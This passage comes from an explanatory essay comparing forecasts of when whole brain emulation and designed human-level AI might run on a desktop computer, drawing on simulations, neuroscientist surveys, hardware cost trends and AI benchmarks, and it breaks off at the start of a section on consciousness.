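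| Computing prices | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by | Futures with no emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curves, Koh and Magee's data | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
| S-shaped curves, Nordhaus's data | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None |

If the failed futures are included, the main version gives a 40 per cent chance of an emulation by 2064 and 60 per cent by 2080. With Nordhaus's data, fewer than half of the futures ever contain an emulation. In the exponential version, an emulation always arrives eventually, but much later, because the curve follows the slower long-run trend and misses the faster growth after 2000. Changing the data or the curve can move the median from 2059 to 2115, which is a drastic change for a forecast about 2100, although Sandberg writes that other data and curves do not change his conclusions drastically.

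Some of the model's assumptions now look too optimistic. The model leaves out memory because Sandberg expected computers to have enough of it many years before they were fast enough, but memory has turned out to be the harder requirement. It also leaves out the cost of scanning. The largest computing budget in the model is a billion dollars, while *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning a human brain would cost about $4 billion with an optimised set-up and about $100 billion with electron microscopes. Finally, the model assumes that scientists can work out how to turn a scan into a working emulation, as Sandberg acknowledges. He asks readers to take the predictions with "a great deal of salt" because they mostly combine his own guesses.

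The 2064 figure sometimes appears without these warnings. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, attributes a 50 per cent probability of emulation by 2064 to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report. The figure comes from the 2014 simulation, and appeared only in the third version of that paper, because the first two used Nordhaus's data, which gives 2059. Since the 2008 report grew out of a workshop of specialists, a reader might mistake 2064 for their joint view.

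In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014), Daniel Eth, Juan-Carlos Foust and Brandon Whale considered scenarios for what might happen by 2063 instead of giving probabilities. They thought the outcome depended most on whether engineers could develop minuscule probes to record from neurons inside a living brain, and whether the people working on emulation would cooperate or compete. Combining these two uncertainties gave four scenarios. They judged it most likely that emulation would arrive and that people would use it for moderately cooperative ends.

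Recording methods have improved quickly since then, but they still fall far short of what a mammal's brain would require. Schons (2025) writes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that recording every neuron in a mouse may not be possible until late this century, if at all. An emulation by 2063 would therefore probably require inferring what neurons do from dead tissue.

### What neuroscientists expect

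*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, *PLOS One*, 2025) provides the most detailed survey evidence, with answers from 312 neuroscientists collected between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published research on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and were 12 per cent of the 273 such researchers reached. The other 279 were 7 per cent of the 3,830 people listed in the programmes of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

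A low response rate can bias a survey if enthusiasts are more likely to answer. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so people had no obvious reason to take part or decline because of their views on emulation. The researchers also paid everyone who finished, $75 in the smaller group and $20 in the larger one. Still, only 230 people completed the survey, and the questions about dates came near the end. Many COSYNE attendees build models of brains, which may make them more hopeful about emulation than other neuroscientists.

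The researchers have a stake in the subject. McKenzie works for a brain preservation organisation, Kendziorra runs a company that preserves people after death in the hope of reviving them, and CryoDAO, a cryopreservation research association, funded the study. They have published the questions and all the answers, so others can check the analysis.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues defined an emulation as a digital version of a brain that copies its internal causal structure so closely that nobody could tell its behaviour from the original's. They asked neuroscientists to consider an animal whose brain had been preserved with aldehydes and deep cold, which keeps its fine structure but stops all activity. Scientists would have a detailed map of that brain, but activity recordings only from other animals of the same species. The median neuroscientist gave a 40 per cent chance that an emulation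 could in theory reproduce the animal's long-term memories. If scientists had also recorded from the same animal while it was alive, the median rose to 62 per cent.

Opinion was more divided than these medians show. When the researchers asked whether anyone could decode at least some memories from a preserved brain, the median answer was 41 per cent, but responses clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent. The 40 per cent figure is also for something harder than the desktop forecast, which requires only a generic human mind. But it covers only what is possible in theory, with no deadline or limit on cost.

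The survey asked respondents for the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that someone would have emulated at least one worm, one mouse and one human. The table shows the median answers.

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Respondents chose from a list of years that went up in tens from 2025 to 2095, then 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". Someone who gave human emulation a 30 per cent chance of ever happening could pick a year for the first question and "Never" for the other two. If the researchers ranked "Never" after 2200, as seems natural, the median of 2125 already accounts for the "Never" answers. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents put the chance of ever emulating a human brain below 10 per cent.

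The list had no options between 2095 and 2125, so the median of 2125 could represent any date from about 2110 to 2137. A straight line between the 10 per cent date of 2075 and the 50 per cent date of 2125 gives roughly a 30 per cent chance of a human emulation by 2100. The main version of Sandberg's model gives 60 to 80 per cent for the same date. His assumption that scans can be turned into working models could explain most of the difference. If that assumption had only an even chance of being true, his figure would fall to between 30 and 40 per cent, close to the neuroscientists' answer.

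The neuroscientists also disagreed about how much detail matters. About 70 per cent agreed that lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths are the main basis of long-term memory, but a majority thought that reading a memory from a preserved brain would at least sometimes require knowing the types and locations of individual molecules. An emulation might use those molecules only to work out how strong a synapse is, which would make scanning harder but add little to the computing. If it had to simulate the molecules, the hardware dates would be decades later.

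### Individual judgements

Schons gives the earliest of the detailed forecasts. In his 2026 essay, he expects a well-tested emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The essay comes with an interactive version of its cost and time model, the Brain Emulation Guesstimator.

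He calls these estimates optimistic. The costs could be ten times higher, and emulating a mouse brain could take ten years longer and a human brain 20 to 50 years longer. His range for a human brain therefore extends from the late 2040s to the late 2090s.

Funding is a weak point in this forecast. Schons estimated that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience over ten years, excluding medical research on the brain. His budget for a single human emulation is several times that, and it still looks low by his own figures, because a simple extrapolation in the same essay puts the cost of the first human connectome alone at about $100 billion. The field is also small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even when neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software are included.

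It isn't entirely clear what kind of emulation Schons's date refers to. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests he means a program with fixed synapses, which could behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but never learn. Schons himself, however, lists changes in wiring due to activity among the requirements for any viable emulation. If the essay's reading is right, a software mind would come later than the late 2040s.

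The mouse date is also tight, because an emulation in the 2030s would have to follow very soon after a complete wiring map of the mouse brain. According to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, researchers expect that map to take another 10 to 15 years, which means about 2036 to 2041. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to map a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a whole one by 2033.

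The McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, asked six of its researchers about copying human minds, and none of them named a year. Ila Fiete thought it could be possible. She cited studies that combine a connectome with training to infer what individual neurons do. But she noted that nobody has shown this can work for a whole brain, where the purpose of most circuits is unknown. Alan Jasanoff found it hard to imagine how it could be done, though he would "never say never". Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on emulating small animals, said that people in Silicon Valley are interested when he mentions whole-brain emulation, while people in Boston are suspicious.

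An associate professor of psychology at the Georgia Institute of Technology is more pessimistic. In a 2025 article, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist*, the professor expects mind uploading to work one day but would be "shocked" if that happened within 100 years, and thinks 200 is possible. One reason is that nobody knows how much detail a model needs. The article is about moving a particular person's mind into a computer, so a generic emulation could come sooner.

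In a 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers defended the argument that human-level AI is possible because engineers could in principle emulate a brain. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), he predicted only that such AI would arrive within this century.

### Earlier predictions

The most prominent prediction to have reached its deadline was wrong. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, told a TED conference in 2009 that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. Blue Brain set out to simulate a rodent's brain in biological detail. The European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013, with a budget of roughly a billion euros over a decade.

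No one had emulated a human or rat brain by 2019. Schons reports that Blue Brain published models of parts of the rat brain with up to 4.2 million neurons. By his figures, the largest model has 2 per cent of the about 210 million neurons in a rat brain, and a human brain has 20,000 times as many neurons as that model. He credits the project with useful tools and data, but says several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected.

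Markram's failure is evidence against short timelines, but researchers now have more to work with than he did. Schons points out that when Blue Brain began there was not even a computational model of a worm, and that researchers have since mapped entire insect brains. But a wiring diagram may not be enough, since the worm's was already 19 years old when Blue Brain began and still hasn't led to a complete emulation. Ray Kurzweil's forecast that computers could simulate a whole human brain in 2025 was also too early, as were Sandberg and Bostrom's hardware dates of 2019.

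People who forecast early dates often have a reason to hope for them. Markram was seeking support for a large project, and Zanichelli and colleagues say they want their report to attract new people to the field. Such forecasts can still be right, since knowledgeable people tend to work on things they believe in, but the forecasters' motives make early tests valuable. Schons's prediction for small brains falls due between 2029 and 2034, and the neuroscientists' median date for the worm is 2045. If both dates pass without a convincing emulation, the human dates that depend on them will look much too early.

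### Would advanced AI shorten the wait?

Most of these forecasters don't say how capable they expect AI to become. AI already traces neurons through microscope images, and a system as capable as a human scientist could also design experiments and write the models. The dispute is over how much of the remaining work AI can speed up.

Schons expects extraordinary acceleration in some parts of the process but doubts that it will extend to the whole, which has dozens of interdependent steps. Tissue takes time to prepare, however clever the experimenter. The work requires skills that take years to learn in the laboratory as well as expensive equipment, and research on human brain tissue raises ethical questions that take time to settle. New discoveries could also add to the work, for example if modeling a neuron accurately turned out to require labeling hundreds of kinds of molecule.

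*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* also puts emulation decades away without human-level AI. It estimates that the physical steps alone would take at least about a year if such AI existed and quickly led to systems far more capable than people.

The longest step, which the essay estimates would take 3 to 12 months, is learning the rules by which neurons respond and change. Researchers would grow human neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and examine their molecules. The neurons take one to three months to mature, and examining them kills them, so each neuron yields only one measurement. Nobody knows how many measurements are needed. The essay estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. AI might be able to replace many of these experiments with molecular simulations, but with present methods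 each simulated measurement costs at least a thousand times as much as a real one.

The next step is to scan and emulate at least one mouse brain and compare the emulation's behaviour with a living mouse's. This takes two to four months if little goes wrong, and scanning a human brain takes another two to four. All the steps together take 7 to 20 months. The essay's opening summary instead says that emulation could come "several years" after human-level AI. That is longer than the essay's own figures require, but it leaves room for failures.

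Even 20 months would be very fast, and the schedule depends on equipment that doesn't exist. The essay calculates that scanning a human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, so scanning it in two to four months would take 48,000 to 96,000. It assumes that factories would build them during the earlier steps. It also relies on fast light microscopes that don't yet show enough detail for tracing. Scanning one human brain with light microscopes that do show enough detail would take about 900,000 microscope-years.

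AI could greatly reduce the human work of tracing neurons. In one sample of human cortex, experts spent more than three and a half hours correcting the tracing of each neuron. At that rate, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, or about 150 million years of full-time work for one person. If AI did all of this work, the largest cost in the older estimates would disappear.

Both authors think that physical work limits how fast the project can go, and they disagree mainly about how often that work has to be repeated. Each failed mouse test could add two to four months, and a fault in how an emulation learns might not show up until months after it started running. The essay suggests that cautious researchers might also want to test monkeys before risking a human brain. Ten failed mouse tests would add two to three years, much less than the decades in most forecasts.

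AI might not make the hardware arrive any sooner. In the main version of Sandberg's model, hardware arrived last in 56 per cent of the futures where emulation succeeded, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. If AI solved scanning and neuroscience tomorrow, the date would stay the same in more than half of those futures. Someone would also have to want an emulation enough to pay for it. According to the 2026 essay, spending on emulation is at most tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. People with human-level AI might see even less reason to copy a brain.

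### From a cluster to a desktop

The first emulation of a human brain will almost certainly run on a large cluster of computers, and an ordinary desktop will be able to run one only later. How much later depends on what delayed the first emulation.

If the estimates for five-compartment neurons are right, the obstacles to emulating a human brain are scanning and neuroscience, not hardware. On paper, the supercomputer El Capitan already has enough speed and memory, although nobody has tested whether spikes could travel between its processors fast enough. Desktops will keep improving while scientists work on the scanning and neuroscience. An emulation could run on a desktop once both the first emulation and a desktop with 3 to 5 petabytes of memory exist. The next table gives that date for Schons's forecast of the first emulation, rounded to 2050, and for the medians of Sandberg's model and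 the survey.

| First emulation | Memory price falls tenfold every 4.8 years | Every 10 years | Every 19 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 2050 | 2067–2069 | 2103–2107 |
| 2064 | 2064 | 2067–2069 | 2103–2107 |
| 2125 | 2125 | 2125 | 2125 |

The later the first emulation, the shorter the lag. If the first emulation comes in 2050, the lag is between zero and 57 years. If it comes in 2064, the lag is at most 43 years. If it comes in 2125, there is no lag even at the slow rate, because desktops will have had enough memory for about twenty years. But 2125 is after the 2100 deadline, so if the neuroscientists' median is right, no desktop will run an emulated human brain this century, however cheap memory becomes.

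The lag is longer if a faithful emulation needs so much more detail that hardware is the last requirement to be met. The first emulation will then use the most powerful computer its builders can afford. If that computer costs $600 million, about as much as El Capitan, and a desktop costs $3,000, the price of the hardware has to fall 200,000-fold. If memory is still the limit, this takes 25 years at the fast rate, 53 at the middle rate and 101 at the slow one.

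| First emulation | Desktop, fast rate | Desktop, middle rate | Desktop, slow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 2075 | 2103 | 2151 |
| 2064 | 2089 | 2117 | 2165 |
| 2125 | 2150 | 2178 | 2226 |

Only two of these nine dates fall before 2100, and both require memory prices to fall as fast as they did before 2007.

Sandberg's model shows the same contrast. He calculated how many emulations a million dollars of hardware would run when the first one arrived. If hardware came last, it would run between a thousandth of an emulation and one. It would have to run about 333 for a $3,000 desktop to run one. If scanning or neuroscience came last, it would run several billion or more in a quarter of the simulated futures, so a desktop could run the first emulation immediately. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take the most extreme of these futures, and many of them would require computers more efficient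 than any conventional chip could be.

Neither table accounts for the power limit of a household socket, which could further delay a desktop emulation or prevent it. A working emulation would help shorten the lag by showing researchers which details they can leave out. If they cut the memory it needs by a factor of ten, the hardware for a desktop version would be ready about 5 years sooner at the fast rate and 19 years sooner at the slow one.

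## Could designed AI reach the desktop first?

Designed AI will probably run on a desktop long before a brain emulation does, if either ever does. It has to match human abilities without simulating brain cells, so it may need thousands of times less computing speed and memory. AI models that fit on one gaming graphics card already match what the best models could do six to twelve months earlier. But no AI system can yet do all the work of a human professional, and nobody knows how large such a system would have to be.

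### Matching abilities instead of cells

A designed mind could need far less computing than an emulation. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains why in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) by comparing two ways a laptop can multiply two numbers. It can multiply them directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Both methods give the same answer, but the simulation is vastly slower.

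He later added an example from video games. A perfectly faithful emulator of the Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, needed a PC with a 3-gigahertz processor, about a thousand times the console's clock speed. In the 1990s, less exact emulators had made the same games playable on 25-megahertz PCs, though they needed patches for some games and didn't always match the original pixel for pixel.

Designers can sometimes save even more computation by not copying the brain at all. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in 2018 that a program far smaller than an insect's brain can beat any human at chess, a game that people once thought demanded the full range of human intelligence. Byrnes estimates that such a program needs fewer than 50 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thought science made better use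 of the human brain than chess does, but he didn't know how much better.

Parts of the brain may also exist only because neurons are slow. Byrnes thinks the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, is largely a workaround for the time signals take to travel. Designed AI running on a chip wouldn't need a cerebellum, but an emulation would have to include one.

### Byrnes's estimate

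Byrnes gives a 75 per cent chance that a single gaming computer from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run a human-level AI at human speed. He gives 85 per cent for a gaming computer that goes on sale in 2033, but allows the AI to run at a fifth of human speed. By human-level he means able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that people have known how to build such an AI for about three years and have spent that time making it more efficient. The percentages are therefore estimates of whether the hardware is sufficient, and don't predict when such an AI will exist.

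For speed, he starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic method and chooses lower numbers. He assumes 10^14 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spike per second at each, and one operation per spike:

10^14 × (0.1 to 1) × 1 = 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s

Carlsmith allowed for up to ten times as many synapses and up to 100 operations per spike. Byrnes suspects that a program using the brain's methods of learning, without simulating neurons, would need perhaps a hundredth of the computing, though he doesn't justify that factor. He therefore treats 10^14 operations per second as a very cautious upper limit. An RTX 4090 graphics card performs 8.3 × 10^13.

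Memory looks like a bigger problem, because 10^14 synapses at one byte each would fill 100 terabytes and the card holds 24 gigabytes. Byrnes argues that the brain stores much less knowledge than its synapse count suggests. He guesses that GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, would compress to 100 gigabytes and holds 100 times as much knowledge of things like vocabulary, celebrities and insects as any person. One person's knowledge of this kind would then take up 1 gigabyte. He thinks it occupies about a tenth of the cortex, which gives 10 gigabytes for the whole cortex. A person would have to store 100 bits every second for 25 years to accumulate that much, while Thomas Landauer's memory experiments suggested a rate of only about two bits per second.

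In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He kept his 75 and 85 per cent figures. The higher limit matters for a desktop because a graphics card can hold 10 gigabytes and read all of it about 100 times per second, while a 2026 desktop would have to keep 100 gigabytes in its main memory and take about a second to read it once.

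Byrnes has a partial answer. People often need a hint before they remember something, so most of their knowledge must be inactive at any given moment. A program could likewise fetch only the knowledge it needs.

### Memory, learning and a missing algorithm

Some readers who replied to Byrnes thought he was measuring the wrong thing. One argued that a graphics card running a brain-like network would have to fetch about a byte from memory for every operation, or 10^14 bytes per second. An RTX 4090 can fetch 10^12, so the work would take a hundred cards. This reader thought compressing the network wouldn't help, because compressed data takes more computing to use.

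Byrnes doubts that the brain makes this trade. He estimates that GPT-3 performs about a tenth as many operations per "thought" as the brain's language areas, yet stores its knowledge more compactly. The reader's own figures gave roughly equal operation counts for the two. Both comparisons are weak evidence because they depend on guesses about what counts as a thought.

Another reader objected that Byrnes's argument was circular because it assumed that a 2022 language model already holds everything human-level language requires. Byrnes responded by asking what the missing hundreds of gigabytes would contain. Programs that recognise speech, interpret images or control robots already exist, and he believes each would compress to less than a gigabyte.

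Long-term learning is harder to fit into a small memory. A brain may need spare capacity to keep track of many unproven ideas until evidence favours one of them. Byrnes accepted this point in 2024 and considers continuous learning essential to a human-level AI. But he guesses that less than 1 per cent of the brain's synaptic activity involves unproven ideas. If he is right, a program could do most of its thinking with a small, fast store of established knowledge and only occasionally consult a larger store of unproven ideas. No one has built a human-level system that works this way. The researcher Jacob Cannell thinks training such a mind would take about a thousand graphics cards because of the memory required.

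The estimate also depends on an algorithm that nobody has found. In *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay from June 2025, Byrnes argues that large language models will never reach human level and that a different kind of learning program will. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning system whose design fits in the genome. He says the AI industry could have missed such a program because people can overlook simple ideas for a long time, such as wheels on suitcases. His argument makes an undiscovered algorithm plausible, but it is not evidence that the algorithm would run on a gaming computer.

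Byrnes thinks that if he is wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss one of the brain's labour-saving principles and use brute force instead. Other estimates call for much more hardware. In early 2023, 108 forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave a median of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the computing power a human-level AI would need five years after the first one is demonstrated. That equals the lower estimate for emulating a brain and is about 3,000 times what a 2026 desktop can do. Windows on Theory's *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) considered models with 10 to 100 trillion parameters, which would fill 5 to 50 terabytes at four bits each, but stressed how uncertain the necessary scale was. At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has said he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity could eventually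 fit such an AI onto a home computer from 1995.

### Training a model and running it

Training sets a model's parameters by showing it a huge number of examples and adjusting the parameters after its mistakes. Running the model means using the finished parameters to produce answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5, its flagship model of August 2025. An RTX 5090 doing ordinary arithmetic would take about 20,000 years to perform that many. But the desktop forecast only requires a desktop to run a model, since a company can train it once in a data centre and let other people copy it.

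In his 2025 essay, Byrnes goes further and expects one consumer graphics card to be enough for training as well. Raising a person to become a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. The writer Holden Karnofsky has estimated the corresponding ratio for present AI at several hundred million, and Byrnes admits he has no good explanation for the difference. Even if Byrnes is right, a desktop that only just matched the speed of human thought would need 20 years to train a program through the equivalent of a human upbringing. Someone with a faster machine would probably do it first and share the result.

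Engineers can also shrink a model after training. The simplest method, called quantisation, stores each parameter in fewer bits. GPT-3's parameters take up 700 gigabytes at 32 bits each but only about 88 gigabytes at 4 bits. Going much below 4 bits tends to make the model's answers worse.

Distillation trains a small model on a larger model's answers. In Epoch AI's data, an 8-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled from its much larger R1 scored 61 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. GPT-4, which had scored 31 per cent two years earlier, has an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters, about 220 times as many. Distillation doesn't explain the whole improvement, because training methods had also advanced.

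A sparse model divides most of its parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each word-piece (a short word or part of a longer one) that it reads or writes. This reduces the arithmetic and the data the processor has to fetch, but not the storage, because any group might be needed next.

### A trillion parameters on a 2026 desktop

Mistral Large 4, a sparse model from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each word-piece. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter:

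storage: 1.05 × 10^12 × 0.5 = 525 gigabytes

data read per word-piece: 49 × 10^9 × 0.5 = about 25 gigabytes

A desktop with an RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of graphics memory and at most about 256 gigabytes of main memory, so the model doesn't fit even in the two combined. The table shows how fast each kind of memory could supply the data if it were large enough to hold the whole model.

| Where the parameters are | Capacity | Reading speed | Word-pieces per second |
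|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics memory | 32 GB | 1,800 GB/s | 73 |
| Main memory | 256 GB | 90 GB/s | 3.7 |
| Solid-state drive | Several terabytes | 14 GB/s | 0.6 |

With both kinds of memory full, about 45 per cent of the parameters would have to stay on the drive. If the model used all its groups equally often, it would produce roughly one word-piece per second, which is slower than speech. Models that reason step by step can write 20,000 word-pieces before they finish, which would take about five hours at that rate. The graphics card's calculating speed would not be the obstacle, because each word-piece needs about 10^11 operations, two for each active parameter, and the card could do a thousand times that many in a second.

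At the fast and slow rates for memory prices used earlier, desktops will have 525 gigabytes of main memory between 2028 and 2032, and graphics cards will have that much between 2032 and 2049. The early dates look doubtful, because Wccftech's *AI Has Taken Over the Consumer GPU Market* (2026) reported that manufacturers planned no new consumer graphics cards for 2026 and that Nvidia had delayed its next generation beyond 2027. An emulated brain would need roughly 6,000 to 9,500 times as much memory as Mistral Large 4, which is not a human-level system.

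### How far desktop models trail the frontier

Epoch AI has also measured how long it takes for the best models' abilities to become available on a single gaming card. It first worked out the largest model that each card can hold. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, which must store the parameters, a record of the text so far, and some supporting software. If the text is about 8,000 word-pieces long, there is room for about 40 billion parameters at four bits each. At 20,000 word-pieces, the record takes up more of the memory, and only about 25 billion parameters fit.

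Epoch AI then compared the best downloadable models within those limits with the best models of any size, using data up to August 2025.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combination of tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (which answers users prefer) | 12.4 months |

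Epoch AI warns that the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests.

A more recent comparison gives a similar result. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in February 2026, has 35 billion parameters, so it would fit on an RTX 5090. It scores about 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. According to Epoch AI's record of the highest scores, the best models passed that level around April 2025, ten months before Qwen 3.5 Flash came out. Because the score is uncertain, the true lag could be from about three months to more than a year.

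Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are closer to the frontier as a group than the ones that fit on a desktop, because many of them are too large for one. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The lag varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. The four-month average is a poor guide to what home computers can run. The 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, for instance, needs about 200 gigabytes of memory at four bits per parameter.

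Software accounts for most of the progress on desktops. Between the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090, Epoch AI's limit on model size rose only from 28 billion parameters to 40 billion, while the best models within the limit became much better. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling five- to tenfold each year, partly because of competition and better hardware. If desktops continued to lag data centres by about a year, they would run human-level AI soon after it first appeared. But a small model can hold only a limited amount of knowledge, and a human-level system might be too large for a desktop graphics card even with better software.

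### Why a high benchmark score isn't enough

A desktop model that equalled human experts on a benchmark might still be unable to do their jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, gives several reasons: benchmarks often measure progress over earlier AI instead of comparing AI with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that even tests based on paid work tend to use well-defined, self-contained tasks. A model could score highly on them without being able to take over a whole profession.

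Hong and her colleagues gave AI systems tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged the results as they would judge a person's work. The leaders in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. In November newer versions of both still fell short of the standard for an employee, as did four other models, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

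AI systems score lower on other tests of realistic work. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare each result with a professional's. The best system completed 15.8 per cent of projects to that standard, up from 2.5 per cent when the benchmark came out, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. AA-Briefcase sets projects that would take several weeks and scatters the necessary information across thousands of emails, messages and files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported in June 2026 that the best model met every requirement on only 3 per cent of the tasks. Stronger models usually met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources.

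All these results are for the best models in data centres, and models that fit on a desktop are weaker. The scores are rising quickly, so they are poor evidence of any lasting limit, but they show that a system can excel at exam questions while failing at much of the work people do. A convincing test of a human-level desktop system would have to include long, unfamiliar projects during which the system learned new skills and kept them.

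### Forecasts of human-level AI

Forecasts of human-level AI differ partly because forecasters set different standards. A Forecasting Research Institute panel required AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The experts' two answers together imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of such AI by 2050.

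Metaculus forecasters expect easier targets to be met sooner. In July 2026 they forecast "weakly general" AI for August 2028. To qualify, a single system must pass a conversation test, a language-comprehension test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. They forecast the "first general AI system" for October 2032. That system must withstand two hours of questioning by people trying to expose it as a machine, answer exam questions, write programs, and assemble a model car by controlling a robot. A system could do all of this and still fall short of the institute's definition.

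The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, closely tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, AI would take about three years to go from day-long tasks to tasks that take a working year, if the trend held for such long tasks. Byrnes, who expects language models to stall, guessed in June 2025 that human-level AI was probably 5 to 25 years away.

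### The two routes compared

The table compares the estimates for the two routes. The figures for designed AI are less certain than they look, because no one has a working human-level system to measure.

| | Copied brain | Designed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (FLOP/s) | 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 | 10^14 (Byrnes), 10^15 (Carlsmith) or 3 × 10^17 (Metaculus, 2023) |
| Memory | 3 to 5 petabytes | From 10–100 gigabytes (Byrnes) to 5–50 terabytes (10–100 trillion parameters) |
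| Median date for the first | 2064 (Sandberg's model) or about 2125 (neuroscientists) | 2032 (Metaculus) or 2050 (experts, if before 2100) |
| Delay before a desktop can run it | From none to a century | Six to twelve months for present models |
| Main obstacle | Measuring a brain and learning how its parts behave | Finding methods that produce the missing abilities |

Designed AI has earlier median dates than emulation and needs less memory. It probably needs less speed too, although the highest estimate for designed AI equals the lowest for emulation. An emulated brain could run on a desktop as soon as it existed, but only if desktops were already powerful enough. Designed AI also has better odds in the two surveys of specialists. The forecasting panel's median expert gave human-level AI an 80 per cent chance by 2100, while the neuroscientists' answers imply about 30 per cent for an emulated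 human brain. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the exact size of the gap means little.

Emulation could still come first if AI research stalled for decades because some essential principle remained unknown. A sufficiently detailed copy of a brain would include that principle even if nobody understood it. The copy would probably be too large to run on a desktop at first, but researchers could experiment on it to find out what the designed systems lacked.

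## Would a software mind be conscious?

Nobody knows whether a software mind would be conscious, because researchers disagree about what consciousness depends on. If it depends on how the parts of a system interact, a faithful enough emulation would be conscious on any computer that could run it. If it depends on the physical structure of the hardware, or on being alive, an emulation on an ordinary desktop would probably feel nothing, even if it behaved like a human. Designed AI is harder to judge than an emulation, because it may share little with a brain beyond its abilities.

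By the philosopher Thomas Nagel's definition, a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. There is presumably something it is like to be a bat, but not a stone. The experience can be as simple as seeing red, without any emotion. Intelligence, by contrast, is the ability to do things such as solve problems, plan and learn. A program could therefore do everything a person does without settling the fifth claim of the desktop forecast, that the software is conscious.

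The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that people confuse intelligence with consciousness because humans have both, and because fluent language seems distinctively human. He accepts that the two may be connected in practice. Feeling regret, for example, probably requires the ability to weigh one plan against another. But even if some experiences require certain abilities, it doesn't follow that everything with those abilities has experiences.

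### The case for conscious emulations

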